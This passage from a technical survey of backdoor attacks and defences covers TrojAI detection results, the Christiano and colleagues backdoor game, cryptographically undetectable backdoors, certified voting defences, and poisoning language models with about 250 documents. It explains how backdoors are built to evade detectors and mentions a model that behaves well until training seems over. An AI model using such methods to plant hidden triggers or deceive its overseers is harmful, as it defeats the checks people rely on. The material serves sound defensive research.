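Combining clearly helped in two rounds and made almost no difference in one. In the August 2020 round it reduced performance, and LASSO did worse than guessing.

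Reese and colleagues explain the benefit with Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Three independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time would give a correct majority with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The independence of the detectors' errors is doubtful, and an attacker can reduce it further. Detectors that search for a small patch will all miss a trigger that warps the image, so adding more of them doesn't help. A vote among the 25 detectors in the January 2022 round wouldn't help either, because most of them missed the phrase trigger. Combining detectors helps only if they rely on different properties of the attack.

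### Can a person recognise the trigger?

A reconstructed trigger is more useful if a person can recognise it. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) tested this with 16 backdoors in an image classifier. It built on a benchmark from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). The benchmark's triggers are patches that the attacker pastes into a picture, styles that change the texture of the whole picture, and natural objects that happen to be in the picture. For example, a clownfish patch makes the network output "albatross", and a real fork makes it output "cicada".

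One entry, FEUD, combines trigger inversion with image generation. It first searches for a pattern that makes the tested model predict the target class. The search favours smooth, high-contrast patterns and penalises resemblance to the target class, so that the result isn't simply a picture of that class. A second model then describes the pattern in words, and an image generator uses the pattern and the description to draw a clearer version.

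Survey participants recognised the clownfish from FEUD's picture 92% of the time, but they recognised two of the style triggers only 5% of the time. Rates for natural objects ranged from 3% to 88%. The clownfish probably did well because FEUD's first step resembles a search for a patch. A texture spread over the whole picture is harder to recognise because it has no outline to recover.

The strength of the backdoor may matter too. The four patches in the original benchmark had attack success rates between 92% and 98%, but the fork worked only 30.8% of the time. A trigger that often fails leaves less for a search to find. FEUD also starts from a known target class, so a buyer who only suspected a backdoor would have to repeat the search for each class.

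### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker may accept a lower success rate in return for a backdoor that is harder to find. This costs little if the attacker can try again. A trigger that works 30% of the time succeeds at least once in five independent attempts with probability

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The TrojAI evaluators tested detectors on such backdoors in two settings. In question answering, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors kept working. In one of the language-model rounds, detectors that had been perfect fell to near chance in the worst case.

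The second result comes from only 12 models. If six were clean and six had backdoors, the AUC would depend on 36 pairs, and moving one backdoored model from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.17. The result shows that a weak backdoor can defeat a detector with a perfect record, but 12 models are too few to show how often this happens. It makes sense that BAIT and similar methods would struggle with weak backdoors, because they look for a reply that the model has learned very firmly.

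### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A network can learn shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and a search for triggers will find these shortcuts as well as planted triggers. The organisers tried to reduce the problem by training their models to resist adversarial examples and by discarding inaccurate models. Even so, the teams had to add filters to their detectors.

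A trigger's success rate isn't enough to tell whether it was planted. In object detection, the Purdue team found patches that fooled clean models more than 50% of the time, while its reconstructions of planted triggers were often imperfect and worked only 50 to 70% of the time. A threshold on the success rate would therefore either flag clean models or miss backdoored ones, so the team also had to use the model's confidence in each bounding box.

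The same team's Ex-Ray compares features inside the network. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes the model label images of cats as dogs. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes ordinary cat images from ordinary dog images, by swapping activations between them until the model gives each the other's label. It then does the same for cat images with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, the pattern exploits the natural difference between cats and dogs, and Ex-Ray treats it as harmless. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2% to 41%.

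The check assumes that a planted trigger doesn't look like a natural feature of its target, so a trigger such as Narcissus could evade it. It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm, since an attacker can exploit a natural trigger, such as Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball. Flagging a natural trigger is a false alarm for a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier, but not for one deciding whether to use the model in a border camera.

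### Removing the backdoor

In its last year, the programme also tested removal, with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a repair that ruins the model can't score well. The model-ruining repair that would get 0.6 on BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate has a fidelity of 0.11.

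SRI's best method for image classifiers corrects the model's internal activations at run time, using 300 clean reference pictures. It had a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. SRI had trained it on 288 models from an earlier round, half of them with known backdoors, so the defender had again seen similar attacks.

Results for language models were much worse. Accuracy here means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. Even 0.52 overstates the entry's success, because a team that changed nothing would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The organisers set the first part of the formula to 1 for clean models, and the leaderboard averages imply that nine of the round's 21 models were clean. Another entry reduced ASR to about 41%, but its models'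 MMLU scores fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

### The organisers' choices and the case for several defences

The organisers designed the attacks themselves, so the results apply to the attacks they chose. In the image rounds, they changed the labels of the poisoned pictures, which leaves out clean-label attacks like Narcissus. Their text triggers were words and phrases, never a style of writing. They also left out backdoors hidden in a network's design, reasoning that a buyer can compare the design with the published one. Even within these limits, they could sample only a small fraction of the possible models. NIST researchers estimated that the settings for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300.

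The organisers sometimes adapted to the detectors. For the Android round, they tested existing detection methods and found that one had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against a particular attack. The teams still reached 0.99 in that round, but they had 120 labelled models to learn from. An attacker who publishes one backdoored model gives the defender no such training set. TrojAI's scores therefore probably overstate how well detectors would do against an attacker who chooses a trigger after studying the detector, although they may be accurate for one who reuses a known attack.

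Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough, and that defenders need to check where data and models come from, inspect the finished model, filter its inputs and monitor its behaviour. They also want more work on certified defences, which come with a proof. For inspection, one of the teams suggests using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This saves time, but a model that passes the first check never reaches the second, so an attacker only has to evade the weight analysis. A defender with enough resources should run both on every model and investigate any model that either one flags, though this will produce more false alarms.

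## A formal game: who picks the trigger and who moves last

The TrojAI results show how particular detectors did against the organisers' attacks, but not whether a better detector would have caught the rest or whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no detector would catch. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model backdoor defence as a game to settle questions like these by proof. The outcome depends heavily on who picks the trigger and what each side knows when it chooses.

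### The rules

The game starts with a class $F$ of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $F$ that rarely differs from $f$ but does differ on the trigger:

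$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must accept the clean pair and reject the backdoored one.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more inputs from $D$, but can label them only with the suspicious function. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

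A trigger in this game is one complete input, such as a photograph of a particular dog, rather than a pattern the attacker can add to any photograph. The defender sees each input as it arrives and decides whether it is the trigger, whereas a TrojAI detector had to classify a model without being given the trigger.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Suppose each function in $F$ outputs 1 on exactly one input, its special point, and 0 on all others, and every input is equally likely. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million such functions.

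The attacker must commit to $f$ before seeing the trigger, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger and $f^*$ has to output 1 there. The only function in the class that does this is the one whose special point is the trigger. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the suspect input, which causes a false alarm in about one clean game in a million.

Now suppose the attacker sees $x^*$ before choosing $f$. The attacker sets $f$ to the function whose special point is $x^*$, and $f^*$ to one with a random special point. The backdoor therefore removes an existing oddity at $x^*$ instead of adding a new one. The two functions still differ on only two inputs in a million. But whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function with a random special point and an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

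The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who picks the trigger outright can also find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. Nothing then identifies either function as the original.

### How often the defender can win

The answer depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways but can't do the same for any four points, which have sixteen possible labelings. The million functions above have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

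For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If $d$ is the VC dimension, the proof puts the best confidence between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, or at one half where these fall lower.

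The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way, makes one of them common and the others rare, and gives the rare ones random labels. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker flips its label. The labels are random with or without the flip, so the defender can only guess whether a label was flipped.

The lower limit comes from a defence based on voting. The defender can trust the function on most inputs but not on the suspect one, so the defender has it label a random sample, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. A 1994 learning method, given $m-1$ examples, mispredicts a new random input at most $d/m$ of the time.

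With a VC dimension of 10, samples of about 1,000 and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time if all the labels are right. The chance that the sample includes an input where $f^*$ differs from $f$ is also at most about 1%, so each prediction is wrong at most about 2% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. This nearly eliminates the errors from altered inputs, because they occur independently in each sample. It may not eliminate the prediction errors, since some inputs could be hard to predict from almost any sample. The proof allows for this and guarantees a win about 97% of the time.

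Larger samples strengthen the guarantee, even though they make each vote less reliable. With about 20,000 examples per sample, up to a fifth of the samples contain an altered input, but votes from the other samples outnumber theirs. The prediction error falls to 0.05%, and the guarantee rises to 99.85%.

The guarantee is much weaker for large models. According to the Alignment Research Center, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. At a VC dimension of 10 million, the guarantee is better than a coin toss only if $\varepsilon$ is below about three in a billion. However, networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, and a defence built on learning should benefit from this too.

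Relearning isn't the only way to do this. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who draws one function $h$ at random from the neighbourhood of the suspicious function $f'$, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$$

Here $P$ is a prior over the class and $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which $h$ and $f'$ disagree. The guarantee is worse by only a logarithmic factor. They consider this approach more promising in practice because a defender might approximate it by randomly disturbing the weights of the existing model instead of training many new ones.

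### What the defender can compute

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can instead use any efficient learning algorithm for the class, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. This can still require a lot of training, since the proof uses about 920 votes for 99% confidence.

The converse fails because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a class of random-looking functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find an $f^*$ close to $f$, so the defender wins by always accepting. A learner, however, finds no pattern in these functions. The proof gives every algorithm access to a shared random function, which real computers don't have. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions would also work.

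Small decision trees are a more natural example, because defending them is much faster than learning them if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. To defend trees with up to 1,000 leaves at 99% confidence, the defender counts the bits the tree checks on the suspect input and rejects the input if there are 17 or more.

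An honest tree rarely uses that many questions. A leaf 17 questions deep receives one input in 131,072, so even 1,000 such leaves together receive less than 1% of inputs. A backdoored tree has to use that many. Suppose $f$ uses $a$ questions to classify the trigger and $f^*$ uses $b$. At least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs gives the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions, and the two trees disagree on all of those inputs, so this share can't exceed $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, then $a+b$ is at least 34. For 99% of random triggers, $a$ is at most 16, so $b$ is at least 18.

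Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it involves examining how the function computes its answer. It is hard to extend. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every input pattern at least an eighth of the time. A defender could not catch this backdoor by looking for gates that receive unusual inputs.

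For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The attacker then "punctures" the key at the trigger, so that it reveals nothing about the output there but can still compute every other output. Next, the attacker hard-codes the wrong output for the trigger and obfuscates the circuit so that the defender can't see the change.

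The defender can read the output on the trigger but cannot efficiently tell whether it has been flipped, although anyone with the original key could check immediately. The circuits differ on only one of $2^n$ inputs, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win. The attacker's advantage here comes entirely from the limit on the defender's computing power.

### Judging a model without a suspect input

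A buyer who inspects a model before using it has less information than the defender in this game. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a model can contain a backdoor that such a buyer cannot find with any efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

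One way to backdoor any model uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. A tester who sends inputs and reads outputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything. Reading the weights might reveal the checker, but wouldn't help anyone produce a working trigger.

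The other construction hides from a buyer who has the weights and the training data as well. It applies to models of the form

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where an honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then turns every angle by half a circle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the output. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A bank could check that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked the random numbers.

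This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key $k$. The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

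One type of backdoor gives its owner an advantage in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values. The attacker knows a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Two different inputs then produce nearly the same output, which could hide a change that should have affected the result. The backdoored and honest weights have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart. Honest models also have such pairs of inputs, and the only difference is that the attacker knows where to find them in the backdoored model.

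These conditions rule out most models that people download. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attack ordinary pre-trained image classifiers instead. They add a sparse signal to the fully connected layers and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images across three kinds of network. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

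The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that a detector can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise added, but it doesn't show this for a clean model without added noise. A repository could refuse models with noisy weights, although it would also reject some harmless ones. The attack also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if the original model were available for comparison.

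An attacker may not need to hide the backdoor completely. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models with backdoors that nobody can efficiently trigger without the secret, even with access to the weights. Inspection might still find something suspicious in such a model, but trigger inversion can't recover a working trigger.

### Removal without detection

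*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds two numbers, with wraparound like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$ and has the program work out $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the results. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. The majority answer over many choices of $u$ is then almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

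The same can work for a model if the true labels follow a simple rule. Suppose they are close to a linear function, and the defender needs an answer for an input $x^*$ that the attacker has chosen. The defender draws two random points on a line through $x^*$, each of which, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably good, and the defender extrapolates from them to $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about $n$ examples. But errors can grow by a factor proportional to $n$.

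Randomised smoothing, a standard defence against adversarial examples, also queries the model at random points, but it picks them close to $x^*$. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Drawing the points from the whole distribution avoids this problem.

The three theoretical settings restrict the attacker in different ways.

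| | Who picks the input to attack | Who picks the data distribution | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Chance | The attacker | Judge one input |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | The attacker | Nature | Judge the model |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | The attacker | Nature | Give safe answers |

Removal therefore requires an assumption about the true labels rather than a random trigger. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that every defence must assume something. The proofs cover labels close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. None of these can separate photos of birds from photos of trucks, so the method can't yet clean an image classifier.

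### Who moves last

Once a supplier has delivered a model, its backdoor is fixed, while the defender can keep trying new methods for years. How much this helps the defender depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. In the game, the defender acts last, but the attacker knows the defender's method from the start. The only thing the attacker can't know is which random samples the defender will draw, and the voting defence relies on that.

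Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on timing. The defender adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is larger than the change the backdoor needs, the trigger has little effect. An attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the defender can't keep increasing the noise without spoiling the answers on clean inputs. The defender therefore benefits from choosing the noise level after receiving the model and keeping it secret.

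The defender can also train the network further, but an attacker can prepare for that too. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives identical outputs and gradient descent never changes its weights. The defender would at least notice that training had no effect, which is suspicious.

Waiting for better detectors doesn't help against every backdoor. A defender would have to solve the lattice problem behind the cosine backdoor to detect it efficiently. Solving that problem still wouldn't expose the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because honest and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution.

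Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study hostile inputs to an honest model, not planted backdoors. They prove that, for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra work after each batch of inputs arrives withstands attackers who would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. In one case the extra work is roughly the square root of the training effort. The tasks are artificial and the proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows that such an advantage is possible but not how common it is.

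Their definitions also distinguish having some defence against each attack from having one defence against every attack. If no single attack beats every defence, only the first is guaranteed. A defender who has to commit first needs the second. For classification tasks that are easy enough to learn, Gluch and colleagues prove that one side always has a single strategy that works against all opponents with, again, roughly the square root of its computing power.

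### Attackers who choose their own triggers

Real attackers do choose their triggers, which undermines the voting defence. The 1% prediction error in the example is an average over random inputs, but an attacker can look for an input that relearned models usually get wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball would be a good choice, because a newly trained model would probably make the same mistake as the suspicious one, and the vote would not detect the backdoor.

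In the white square example, the attacker may gain nothing by choosing the trigger. Suppose the defender uses the suspicious model to label clean photographs, then trains new models on those photographs and labels. None of the photographs contains the square, so the new models never learn the rule. They classify the dog with the square as a dog, while the suspicious model classifies it as a truck, and the defender can notice the disagreement. This defense fails if the photographs come from the poisoned training set, where one in twenty has the square.

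The game is also harder for the defender than many real attacks, because its trigger comes from the ordinary distribution of inputs and so doesn't look unusual. A defender may notice a white square or a made-up word such as "BadMagic" before consulting a second model.

The attacker in the game can also choose $f^*$ directly, which someone who only poisons data cannot do. Kaneko's result on hard-to-learn rules therefore implies that a poisoner cannot produce the obfuscated circuit. He tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers and a rule that depended on a secret. When the secret was which number mattered, the backdoored models followed the rule on 86 to 94% of new inputs, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples recovered the rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the secret was a random weight for every number,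 both the models and the defender stayed close to 50%, even though the models had memorised most of their training examples.

Kaneko also tried using PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, to produce the labelled examples for backdoors that require several strings to appear together. This worked for up to eight strings but needed more samples, and most runs failed with ten. An attacker who is limited to poisoning can therefore still make the trigger hard to find.

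The Alignment Research Center designed the game with a different adversary in mind, a model that learns during ordinary training to behave well until it finds clues that training is over. Nobody plants this change in behaviour, and the model's own reasoning determines what sets it off, so a random trigger is a poor substitute. Relearning might also reproduce the problem, because a similar training process caused it. The Center suggests replacing the random draw with other limits on the attacker. One version would let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can record a training run.

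## Defences meant to hold for any trigger

The voting defence in Christiano and colleagues' game works because the trigger is chosen at random. When the attacker chooses the trigger, a defender can still assume a limit on something else about the attack, such as the number of poisoned examples, the backdoor's effect on the model's scores, or how easily the model learns the trigger. These defences don't need a list of triggers, but each one fails against attacks outside its limit.

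### A vote that a few examples can't change

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples. The defender splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and outputs the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by $k$. It depends only on the image itself, so a poisoned image can't move any other image to a different part.

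An inserted picture therefore affects one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. Suppose 180 models vote "dog" and 50 vote "truck". After 64 insertions, the count is at worst 116 to 114, and "dog" still wins. A 65th insertion could produce a tie at 115, which goes to whichever class comes first in the list. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the attacker can't change the result with

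$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, or with any smaller number. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned picture gives the attacker complete control of a model, so it holds whether the picture contains a white square or a warp, and whatever its label is. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the attacker in the truck example, who alters 2,500 pictures, makes 5,000 changes.

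If the attacker stays within the budget, the vote gives a picture with a trigger the same label it would have had without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't have worked on an unpoisoned model. The vote gives no protection against Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball, and perhaps none against AdvDoor, whose pattern the attacker computes to fool ordinary models.

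The defender also has to guess the attacker's budget. An attacker who spreads 400 poisoned pictures over most of the 230 parts could win the vote on triggered pictures by a wide margin. The formula would then give a large number for "truck", because it measures how hard the result is to change, not whether the attacker has already changed it.

### What the guarantee costs

The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still certain to be right on half of the test pictures.

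| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

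With $k$ models, the guarantee covers at most $k/2$ changes. Using more models raises this limit, but each one has less training data. With a thousand models on CIFAR-10, each trains on only 50 pictures, and their predictions differ so much that the guarantee is useless for most test pictures. Even the best setting for CIFAR-10 tolerates only nine changes, and its accuracy is about 20 points below that of an ordinary model.

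*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets stronger certificates from the same models by adding a second round of voting between the top two classes. Combined with an improved version of the partition method, this gave gains of around 12 to 27% over the previous best certificates. Better voting rules may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

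Efficient learning helps a lot. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can safely learn general features from all the pictures first and use the partitions only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 then reach 89.0% accuracy and tolerate 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that one changed label is enough to control a model. It calculates how many are needed, using a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, ten models tolerated 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models did under the old assumption. Neither result covers the white square, because adding it requires changing the pictures.

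*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates without partitions by using differentially private training, which caps each example's influence and adds random noise.

### The budget against 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters,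 those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Results were similar for fine-tuning, where adding a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that follows pretraining, or whether more complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents.

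To guarantee that 250 insertions can't change the result, whichever class wins ties, a defender needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. The study's largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The defender would have to replace one large model with 501 models that are each 500 times smaller, and the guarantee would hold only when all 501 agreed.

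A vote among far fewer models might work in practice. The proof assumes that one document is enough to control a model, but in these experiments even a hundred were not enough. If the defender splits the data into five parts, each model gets about 50 of the 250 documents, which is probably too few. The attacker would then need about 1,250 documents, or 750 if they know the hash function and can target three of the five parts. This is unproven, and an attacker who can publish 250 poisoned web pages can probably publish 1,250.

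*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tunes a copy of the same one-billion-parameter language model on each. This protects only the fine-tuning data. The certificate covers attacks that turn one valid tool call into another. In the median test case, the attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to succeed, which is almost the maximum.

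Without an attacker, the vote among the 500 copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay. All the copies share the same pretraining, so if an attacker had planted a backdoor at that stage, every copy could have it and they could all vote for the attacker's choice.

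Voting can help against far more poisoning than the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences and had 20 models vote on each token. The highest attack success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%, although a guarantee for 20 models covers at most ten changes to the dataset.

### A class that can win by too much

A buyer who receives a finished model can't split its training data. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look instead for an effect on the model that doesn't depend on the type of trigger. Suppose the classifier gives class $c$ the score $g_c(x)$ for a picture $x$. For each class, the defender searches all possible pictures, including meaningless ones, for the largest lead over the nearest rival:

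$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

This number, the maximum margin, tends to be unusually large for the attacker's target. The model overfits to the trigger because it is much the same in every poisoned picture, whereas real trucks vary in shape, colour and angle.

A linear model shows why. Let $g_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$, and suppose that training gives the correct label of every picture a lead of at least $\tau$. For a clean picture $x$ of a dog, and for the same picture with an added trigger $v$ and the label "truck",

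$$(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{truck}})\cdot x\ge\tau,\qquad (w_{\text{truck}}-w_{\text{dog}})\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the two gives $(w_{\text{truck}}-w_{\text{dog}})\cdot v\ge 2\tau$. The trigger alone raises the score for "truck" relative to "dog" by at least $2\tau$, because it has to cancel the lead of "dog" and then create one for "truck".

The defender fits a distribution to the margins of all classes except the largest, and flags the model if a margin as big as the largest would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This requires no clean pictures and took about 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. The next table shows the share of models that each detector classified correctly, with 30 models per setting. For a backdoored model, the detector also had to name the right target. ABS is designed to detect patches and blended patterns, and PT-RED to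 detect faint patterns added to the picture.

| Detector | Clean models | Faint chessboard | BadNets patch | Single-colour patch | Blended patch | Worst of ten backdoor settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| ABS | 93.3% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| PT-RED | 76.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| ABS and PT-RED together | 66.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
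| MM-BD | 86.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% |

MM-BD also detected all ten WaNet models, eight of ten models with input-specific triggers, and all five models that Wang, Xiang and colleagues had trained with differential privacy. That training used little noise and reduced clean accuracy to 58.1%, but the ASR was still 87.6%, so a small amount of noise is not a defence by itself.

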